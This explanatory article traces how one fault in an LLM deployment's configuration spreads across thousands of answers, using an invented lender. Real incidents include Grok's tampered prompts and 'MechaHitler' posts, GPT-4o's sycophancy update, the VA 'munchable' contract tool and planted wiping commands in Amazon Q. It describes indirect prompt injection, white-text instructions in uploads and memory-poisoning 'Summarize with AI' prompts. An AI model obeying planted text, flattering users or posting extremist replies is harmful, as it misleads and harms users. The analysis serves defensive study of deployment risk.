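# How one configuration error spreads through thousands of AI interactions, and why the outputs are hard to trace

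## What decides what a deployed AI system says?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and run them on their own servers. Deployers are organisations that rent access to the models and use them in products, such as assistants and search tools, or to help make decisions. The answer a user sees depends on the model, the user's message and the configuration, which includes standing instructions, settings, documents and other software. Many users' requests run through the same configuration, so a single mistake in it can change thousands of answers, and it is often hard to work out afterwards which answers changed or why.

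In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) argues that anyone judging an AI system should evaluate the deployed configuration, because the same model can perform very differently in different setups. On FreshQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 was between 32.6% and 49.0% more accurate with a search step in front of it than alone.

The running example is an invented lender. When a loan officer opens an application, the lender's software sends it to a rented language model, which returns a recommendation with a short reason. "Refer" means that an underwriter should check the application by hand, and "proceed" means that it can go through the ordinary automatic checks. The lender's policy is to refer any application where repayments would take more than 35% of monthly net income or where staff cannot easily verify the income. The model handles 4,000 applications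 a day.

### From probabilities to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until likely continuations score high. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", training penalises it and adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely next time. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, as Lin stresses, and the model does not learn from its conversations, so learning from Monday's applicants cannot explain why the lender's assistant behaves differently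 on Tuesday.

Picking the token is a separate step with its own settings. The software can always take the likeliest token (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

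Suppose that for a borderline application, the model gives "refer" a probability of 0.8 and "proceed" 0.2 at temperature 1. The probability of "refer" rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature 2. Temperature 0 conventionally means greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The top-p setting limits sampling to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.8 and temperature at 1, only "refer" would be left.

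If 100 of the day's 4,000 applications are borderline in exactly this way, about 20 do not reach the underwriter at temperature 1, compared with 6 at temperature 0.5 and 33 at temperature 2. Nothing has broken in any of these cases. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the software draws those tokens in the same way, so two runs can diverge well before the recommendation.

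### The path of one request

Before the model runs, the lender's software assembles its input. The software places the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see, before the user message, which is the application. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes three parties that the model has to serve: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. The lender is an operator and writes its own system prompt.

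A provider writes the system prompt for its own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt for its Claude apps, and those updates do not apply to the API. The programmer Simon Willison tracks the changes, and his *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) compares the versions for two models released ten weeks apart. Outsiders still cannot always tell which prompt was used in a particular chat, because Anthropic publishes one version per current model but also uses others, for instance when web search is on.

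The next factor is memory, a word that misleads people. Lin distinguishes what training left in the weights, what is in the current input, and product memory, which the product stores elsewhere and inserts when it seems relevant. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe a memory that users can inspect, edit and delete, on by default for individual plans and off for team and enterprise customers. The lender's assistant stores short notes on a customer's earlier applications. It also retrieves passages from the current lending policy and adds them to the input.

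Some information the model needs, such as the applicant's credit record, is in neither place. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that a model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call with parameters, the surrounding system executes the call, and the result may go into a further prompt. One loan application can therefore involve several runs of the model. The prompt must also describe each tool and when to use it, so the tool descriptions are part of the instructions.

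The lender's software names a model in every request, but providers differ in how consistently a name refers to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one set of weights for as long as the ID lasts, though some older models also have aliases that move to the newest snapshot. Google, by contrast, began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. A lender that logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model from that day on.

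Routing can also change which model answers from one request to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may continue with another model once users reach a usage limit. For example, subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. ChatGPT can also choose between a faster and a slower model based on how hard the question looks. The Decoder reported that many users found this opaque when it first appeared.

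Control over decoding has been moving from deployers to providers. Google deprecated temperature and its companion settings on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave them out. (The lender uses an older model that still accepts a temperature.) Developers can still set the effort level, which governs how deeply the model reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high. If a deployer has never set the level, swapping one model for the other changes costs, delays and results without producing an error message.

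The infrastructure that runs the model also affects what it says. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change while the model ID and the weights stay the same. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, the company says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

The output filter runs last and can block or replace an answer. Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets deployers re-run a declined request on an older model, which does not have the first model's reasoning.

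Outsiders can mistake a filter's effects for the behaviour of the model behind it. When the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise the country's ruling party, CSET attributed the refusals to the layer around the model, because they disappeared when people ran the downloaded weights themselves. Lin attributes the censorship partly to the weights and partly to the filters, and points to independent groups that retrained or edited the weights to remove it. Lin's account is more convincing, because these groups would not have needed to change the weights if the filters alone had caused the refusals. Outsiders could test DeepSeek without its filters because its weights are published, but the lender can't do the same with its rented model because it has no access to the weights.

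For the lender, control over the path and its pace of change look like this:

| Part of the path | Who controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The loan officer, and the applicant who filled in the form | Every request |
| System prompt | The lender | A few times a month |
| Memory | The lender's software, from earlier applications | After each application |
| Retrieved documents | The lender's policy team; applicants, for the files they upload | With each policy revision or upload |
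| Tool results | Outside services such as the credit bureau | Every request |
| Model version | The provider releases and retires it; the lender chooses | Every few months, sometimes sooner |
| Routing | Mostly the provider | Possibly every request |
| Decoding settings | The lender, while the provider accepts them | Rarely, or with a new model |
| Serving hardware and software | The provider | At times the lender does not learn of |
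| Output filter | The provider, plus the lender's own checks | With each side's software updates |

### Misconfiguration, manipulation and ordinary error

Suppose the assistant recommends "proceed" for a self-employed applicant whose case an underwriter should have reviewed. An employee updating the system prompt may have typed 53% where the policy has 35%. This is a misconfiguration, meaning a configuration that differs from what the responsible people intended or has effects they did not intend. A misconfiguration can happen even if nobody types anything wrong, such as when a model swap raises the effort level without anyone noticing and shifts the recommendations.

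The model may instead have received a manipulated prompt. Someone without authority could have deleted the sentence about income that staff cannot verify, or the applicant could have uploaded a bank statement with a line in white type instructing the assistant to recommend "proceed". The cause could also be ordinary model error, where every setting was as approved and nobody interfered, but the model mistook a yearly income for a monthly one.

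All of these faults produce the same one-word recommendation, but they affect different numbers of applications. The typing mistake affects every application with repayments between 35% and 53% of income, the white text affects one, and the misread income recurs wherever applicants fill in the form ambiguously. The faults also need different repairs. Correcting the number fixes the typing mistake, but it doesn't remove an intruder's access to the prompt or stop a model from confusing months with years.

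Some failures fit more than one category. CSET attributes a period of conspiratorial answers from the chatbot Grok to sabotage of its system prompt, which is clearly manipulation. It attributes a period of flattery in ChatGPT in April 2025 to changes in training. Such a change is a model flaw for the provider, but for a deployer that has just adopted the new version it is also a misconfiguration, because the model version is part of the configuration and nobody wanted the effect.

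### Three meanings of "how was this output generated?"

The self-employed applicant who got the loan in March cannot keep up the repayments and complains in June that nobody checked the application. The lender's compliance team asks how the assistant arrived at "proceed". The team could be asking which configuration was live, whether the computation can be repeated, or why the model answered as it did.

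Only records can show which configuration was live at a given time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case similar to the lender's, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need the model version, the prompt templates, the decoding settings and the switches that controlled which customers got which version. Ojewale et al. argue that in many organisations these details are scattered across logs, configuration files and email threads.

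Suppose the lender has kept all of it, and the team sends the March application through the March configuration ten times at the original temperature of 1. It gets "refer" eight times and "proceed" twice, so it cannot reproduce the March answer on demand even though it knows exactly what was live. Lowering the temperature does not guarantee the same output either. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows four different texts from five runs of one request at temperature 0, with the same seed (a number that fixes the random draw) and the same identifier for OpenAI's server configuration. Microsoft likewise describes the seed as a best effort without a guarantee. The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave developers six months' notice, from July 2026 to January 2027, that the company would remove a group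 of older audio and transcription models.

Getting the same answer in June as in March does not show which prompt was in use in March. If the applicant's repayments came to 30% of the income on the form, a prompt with the correct 35% limit and a prompt with the mistaken 53% limit could both produce "proceed".

Rerunning the system also doesn't explain its answer. The team could get "proceed" in all of a hundred runs and still not know whether the recommendation depended on a misread income, a passage in the retrieved policy or the applicant's postcode. To find out, someone has to change one element at a time and compare the results, or examine the inside of the model. The findings apply to the system tested, so if the prompt has changed since March, an explanation that is correct for the June system may be wrong for the March recommendation.

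The assistant attached the reason "income appears stable" to its March recommendation. The software sampled those words token by token, just as it sampled the recommendation. If the team asks the model in June what the reason meant, the model will generate a new answer, because its weights hold no record of the March application.

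## How does one change reach thousands of conversations?

If a mistyped limit caused the June complaint, other applicants were affected too. Every request reads the same file, so each one picks up the error directly from the moment the employee saves it.

The number of affected answers is a simple product:

affected answers = requests per hour × share of requests affected × hours until removal.

The exposure window is the number of hours from when a fault goes live until someone has fully removed it. The lender receives 4,000 applications in a ten-hour day, or 400 an hour. Suppose that 12% of applicants would spend between 35% and 53% of their income on repayments, and that the wrong limit stays live for three working days. The assistant then answers 12,000 applications under the faulty prompt. The fault can change the recommendation in 400 × 0.12 × 30 = 1,440 of them and makes no difference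 to the other 10,560.

A deployer can limit the share of interactions a change affects by sending only part of the traffic through the new configuration before full release. If the lender had tried the new prompt on 5% of applications for those three days, the typing mistake would have affected about 72 applications. Once a change is live everywhere, the main thing the deployer can still control is how quickly to remove it.

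On a large public service, even a short fault can affect many replies. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in public when someone tags it in a post on the social network X. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports a mean of 13,088 Grok replies an hour between August and November 2025. At that rate, Grok would post about 209,000 replies during a 16-hour fault. Half of the replies in the study had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) also reports small audiences for replies from March to May 2025. The damage from a fault in such a bot therefore comes mostly from the number of replies it alters, apart from the few that people screenshot and share.

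### Scattered errors and shared errors

Ordinary model errors follow a different pattern. If each of 10,000 answers independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 100 will be wrong, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Almost every batch of that size will contain between 70 and 130 wrong answers.

Now suppose that each batch has a 1% chance of a fault that makes all 10,000 answers wrong, and otherwise contains no errors. The average is still 100 errors per batch, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995. If the lender hired enough underwriters to catch 100 mistakes per batch, they would usually find nothing to correct, but a faulty batch would contain 100 times as many mistakes as they could handle.

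Most real faults fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* answers each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With 10,000 answers and a 1% error rate, a correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of the total number of errors from about 10 to about 100. A correlation too weak to notice in any pair of answers can therefore account for most of the variation in the total.

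An accuracy test of the lender's assistant under the correct prompt measures only the scattered errors, not the effect of a number that an employee mistypes next week. Running each application twice doesn't reveal the mistake either, because both runs use the same prompt. The one advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction stops it for everybody, whereas scattered errors need attention case by case.

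### Three faults in Grok

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". X users spotted the line because xAI let anyone read the prompt. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". His claim fits the open prompt better than it fits the release process, which let one person change every answer on a subject.

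The next fault was much easier to notice. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make the bot give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, many people who tagged Grok about other topics got a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, which Grok answered with remarks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them.

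xAI's statement, which the technology news site VentureBeat printed in full, called the edit unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. The company did not say who had made it. It promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its history of changes. Someone had got an unreviewed edit into production three months after the first one, so the checks were at least overdue.

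According to Platformer, two computer scientists had already suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the way to change a bot's output very quickly if you don't care about side effects. A prompt edit takes a minute and applies to the next request, while changing a model's internals takes more work. When Anthropic gave a version of Claude an artificial obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, its researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them.

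The July fault began at about 11 pm Pacific time on the 7th, when xAI updated code that helps prepare input for the model behind its X bot. The update added to that input a set of old instructions that the company had meant to stop using. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm, 16 hours after the update, so it stayed online for at least three hours after they noticed.

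To find the lines responsible, the staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. One line they identified described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These instructions might only make the bot chatty in an ordinary thread, but they led it to join in when a thread was full of extremist posts, because the posts are part of the model's input. Outsiders can plant instructions in posts for the same reason.

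The July instructions could therefore apply to every reply while producing bad replies only some of the time. If the bot was as busy in July as in the autumn, a 1% rate would mean about 2,100 bad replies, and a 0.1% rate about 210. July may have been quieter, because xAI opened the feature to all X users only in early August. Counting the surviving posts would underestimate the total, because The Decoder found that some of the offending posts were already gone.

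xAI deleted the extra instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and tested the repair on simulations of the threads that had set the bot off. It also said that it evaluates changes to the bot before releasing them. Those evaluations either did not cover the upstream update or failed to include a thread of the wrong kind.

### What the published prompts could show

By July, xAI had been publishing its prompts on GitHub for almost two months, and people were consulting them. Over the holiday weekend before the fault, the company had added public instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote about this change in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* on the morning of 8 July, while the faulty update was still live. When the antisemitic posts became news,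 outsiders already knew of a change that might explain them. The fact-checking site PolitiFact discussed the posts alongside the weekend edit, and The Decoder reported that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the night of 8 July.

xAI later blamed different text. Willison looked for the sentence about offending the politically correct and found that it was not in the history of the published prompts. The repository contained the prompt file, whereas the model received that file plus whatever the upstream code added to it. Someone who read every public revision would have learned about the weekend edit and nothing about the update on Monday night.

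The timing gives some support to xAI's account. The public line about politically incorrect claims was in place by 6 July, but the crisis came on 8 July, after the upstream update. On 15 July, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which would be a strange decision if its staff believed that this instruction had caused the crisis. The public and deprecated instructions may still have worked together. Settling that would require the full text that the model received on 8 July, which the repository does not contain.

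xAI's publication of its system prompts made other checks possible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters ran 41 political questions through Grok's API with system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This is good evidence about the edits xAI published, but the same method would miss the July fault because the reporters could not include instructions that were never in the repository.

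By November 2025 the repository also covered the text that xAI inserts ahead of requests through its API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no such disclosure from Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading models. Grok has a public history of faults partly because xAI has published more for people to examine.

### A fault in training: GPT-4o in April 2025

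Deleting a sentence was enough to end the February fault, but a fault in the weights is harder to undo. One such fault arose when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The training change reached users the same way a prompt edit does, because every conversation that used GPT-4o now ran on the new weights.

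The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each had looked beneficial by itself. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal can reward agreement. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

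OpenAI tested the changes in combination, using automated evaluations and an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version. Both looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting it, because it measured users' approval, which a sycophantic model seeks. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on their impressions alone. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later described this as "the wrong call".

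The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In terms of the exposure formula, the prompt change reduced the share of answers affected and the rollback ended the window. The first users had the new model for about five days, whereas some of the faults in Anthropic's incident reports lasted for weeks.

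OpenAI now says it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also admitted that it did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company building on GPT-4o through ChatGPT would have had little warning that its assistant's judgement had changed, and could not have restored the old weights itself.

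### One prompt, thousands of contracts

The same arithmetic applies when an organisation runs one prompt over a batch of documents, except that the number of documents replaces requests per hour multiplied by hours. A single run can produce all the faulty outputs.

In March 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency needed to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, one of its software engineers, wrote a tool that used OpenAI models to label contracts as "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. Lavingia finished the first version on the second day in the job. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of results, and found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

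This prompt was flawed from the start rather than tampered with, so there was no earlier, correct version to restore. It included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but too little information to identify them, and it left terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined. The software also passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, although contracts often begin with little more than summary information. ProPublica found a form of the phrase "direct patient care" in nearly all of the model's justifications. The model marked internet service for the department's offices as munchable because it was several steps removed from clinical care. It also marked the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, as munchable after failing to find any of the details it was supposed to extract.

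The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Independent misreadings would have produced many different wrong amounts. ProPublica traced individual errors to outdated versions of contracts and irrelevant numbers on the page, but the repeated figure suggests a shared cause in the prompt, the model or the way the software supplied the text.

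Later revisions of the prompt seem to have pushed the errors toward flagging too many contracts. ProPublica found clarifications only for cases where an earlier version had flagged too few, and corrections of that kind also make a tool flag more contracts that it should leave alone.

It is less clear how far the faulty labels led to faulty decisions. Lavingia said that staff corrected the contract values and that no contract ended without human review, and the department described multiple reviews by its own experts. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, though both the email and those complaints predate Lavingia's tool. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but could not show that the label was the reason. The prompt could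 have affected decisions on all 2,000 flagged contracts, but the number wrongly cancelled may be much smaller.

ProPublica could examine the tool in this detail because it had both the prompt and the results. Its journalist Brandon Roberts told the journalism network GIJN that the prompt was long, confusing and full of ambiguities, and that the results showed where it had gone wrong. People investigating Grok in July had the bad results but not the complete prompt.

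### Many organisations, one model

How far a fault spreads depends on where in the path it occurs. xAI said its July update affected only the bot on X, because the deprecated instructions were in the bot's own code and the underlying model was unchanged. The lender's typing mistake would likewise go no further than the lender. But a fault in a model's weights or a provider's servers can reach every organisation that rents the model.

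Researchers call this dependence on a common system algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper on AI forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern in 2021: if institutions all use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them, and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Trying another lender may therefore not help the self-employed applicant. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same point using loan approvals at different banks, where applying elsewhere protects people much less if the errors are correlated.

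A Stanford team compared nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, before the current language models. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (Stanford HAI, 2023) reports that in every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than their individual error rates would predict. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the others already classified correctly.

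Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

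Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% still got none. If all 20 firms used the same model in the same way, they would pick the same people and leave out 75%.

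The random market is an extreme comparison for these figures, because some of the excluded applicants may be poor matches for the job, and 20 sensible human recruiters would also agree about many of them. Kim and colleagues also cite a counterargument by Peng and Garg that applicants can be better off on average in a monoculture, because those who do well get several offers and have more choice, while the number of people hired stays about the same. But a higher average doesn't help an applicant whom every firm rejects because of the same mistake.

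One response is to ask several models and combine their answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested how much this helps by having AI agents forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are together worth *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, by the same correction as in the variance formula above. The correlation was 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The paper also reports that a market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. The correlation fell to 0.40 across different models, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

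A second model from another provider would therefore give the lender some protection against faults in the first, though less than one might expect from using two providers. It would not protect against the mistyped limit if the lender sent both models the same system prompt.

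## How do planted text and reused outputs carry a fault further?

The lender could approve every change to its system prompt and still get wrong recommendations because of other text the assistant reads. The system prompt, the application, the retrieved policy passages and the notes from memory all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can influence the answer. If someone puts instructions into a document, the model may follow them as if the lender had written them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

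In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark which text is data, and training can teach a model to favour its operator's instructions, but these methods only make an attack less likely to work. David C therefore doubts that the problem will ever be fixed completely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise warns that developers cannot solve the problem once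 and move on.

Filters that look for known attack phrases are weak because an attacker can rephrase the text endlessly. David C recommends limiting what a system can do once it has read an outsider's text. A planted line can do less damage if the lender's assistant can only recommend "refer" or "proceed" than if it can also pay out loans.

### How one text reaches many sessions

A line of white type in one applicant's bank statement affects one application. To affect thousands, a text has to be somewhere that many sessions read. The exposure formula then needs two shares instead of one:

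affected answers = requests per hour × share that retrieve the text × share in which it changes the answer × hours until removal.

Suppose someone slips a misleading sentence into a policy document that the assistant retrieves for self-employed applicants, who submit 15% of the applications. The assistant reads the sentence 60 times an hour. If the sentence changes one recommendation in four, 450 applicants get a different recommendation in three working days.

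The lender can count retrievals from its own document store, but nobody can see how many assistants have read a page on the open web. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a monthly archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial hits were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions included pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI tools away from a site. Malicious instructions were few and mostly crude, although detections of them rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media, and it counted pages, so it did not measure how often assistants obeyed the instructions.

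Removing a single page may not be enough. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several web domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

Planted text can also travel between agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps. If one agent summarises a document for another, the summary may pass on a planted instruction, and the second agent never receives the original document. Planted text can also spread through a shared document store, because one session can retrieve what another has saved. The evidence for these two routes comes mainly from simulations. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) cites one by Wang and colleagues in which different models communicated through a shared store and became more alike over time.

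### Recommendations planted in memory

Persistent memory mostly spreads a fault over time within one person's account, because a saved sentence can reappear long after the user has forgotten where it came from.

Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies using this for marketing, through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or in emails. Clicking a button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten prompt that requested a summary but also tried to store a recommendation for the company. The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers could read the prompts because the links contained them.

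The figure of 50 counts distinct prompts, and the number of assistants that stored one could be far higher or close to zero. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone received different advice. It said that success varied between products and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The research is good evidence that companies are trying this technique, but it does not establish that the technique works on a large scale.

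Memory can also carry errors that nobody planted. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, includes cases where a model saves something that was never in the conversation, or infers too much from loosely related remarks. The lender's assistant might turn "income appears stable" into a note that staff have verified the income.

### A tampered coding assistant

An extension is a small program that adds features to another program, and any instructions in it reach every computer where it is installed. In July 2025, an intruder added text to Amazon's Q Developer extension, which puts an AI assistant into a popular code editor. The text was an instruction for the assistant to wipe users' computers, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported.

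According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token with overly broad permissions let the intruder change the extension's public code, and the release process automatically included the change. The intruder made the change on 13 July, and Amazon published the tampered version on 17 July without noticing. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) dates the first warnings from outside security researchers to 23 July and the clean version to the next day, so the tampered version was available for about a week.

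TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* puts the extension at nearly one million installs. That figure covers the whole extension and is a poor guide to how many people received the tampered version. AWS found that the code had gone out to customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, and changed no customer systems. The intruder said the commands were defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security, according to SC Media. On either account, Amazon distributed the planted text widely, and nobody has shown that it did damage.

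Withdrawing the release did not delete the copies that people had already installed. AWS asked users to replace those copies and any versions that other developers had built from the same code. Exposure to such a file therefore continues until the last user updates.

Shared project files can carry commands too. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind its coding assistants. If a developer opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The bulletin describes no attack that used the flaw.

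### When outputs return as inputs

A fault can also keep causing errors after it is fixed if someone stores a bad output and a model later reads it. This happened to xAI after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reported that the posts were deleted, and the company also removed the cause. But when users asked the Grok 4 model for its surname, it had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier name. Willison quoted xAI's explanation on 15 July, a week after the original posts. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity. The meme stayed on the web, where any other system with a search tool could still find it.

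The lender could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it corrects the mistyped limit after three days. By then, the assistant has saved a note in its memory for each of the 1,440 applications with a changed recommendation, such as "previous application needed no manual check". If 5% of those customers apply again within a year, the assistant will read 72 of these notes even though its prompt is now correct.

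An error can persist in later outputs even when fewer of them endorse it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write short articles over five rounds from a mixture of sources, most of which contained a false version of some fact. From the third round on, some writers also received the previous round's articles, while others received more outside material instead. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by the writers who received earlier articles and in 85 of 96 by the others. However, only 14 articles in the first group endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the second.

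The models had partly turned assertions into reports of what other people believed. For example, articles about a NASA briefing in Washington mentioned Houston as the location given in community posts. That wording is more careful, but it still gives the next writer the wrong city. The effect is small, and six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so other models may not behave the same way.

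Liu also tested a repair that replaced the false detail in earlier articles with a vague reference but left the outside sources alone. The repair made almost no difference. In one of two runs on the main set of facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 36 of 48 articles, whether or not the earlier articles contained it. Cleaning up a model's old outputs does little good while the original source is still in circulation.

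Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, simulated a tighter loop in which a model answered a question ten times using web pages, another request turned one answer into an article, and the article replaced one of the pages before the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for more general questions, paraphrased each other. Across this and two similar designs, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. For GPT-5.2 Chat, 3% of the questions that compared products, places or other named things had collapsed at the start, and 23% had collapsed after one page was replaced.

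Chance played a large part in what survived. In one run, Half-Life went from appearing in all ten answers about the best video games to appearing in none. A factual mistake might also spread to every answer or vanish by chance, although the simulations measured variety and did not track mistakes.

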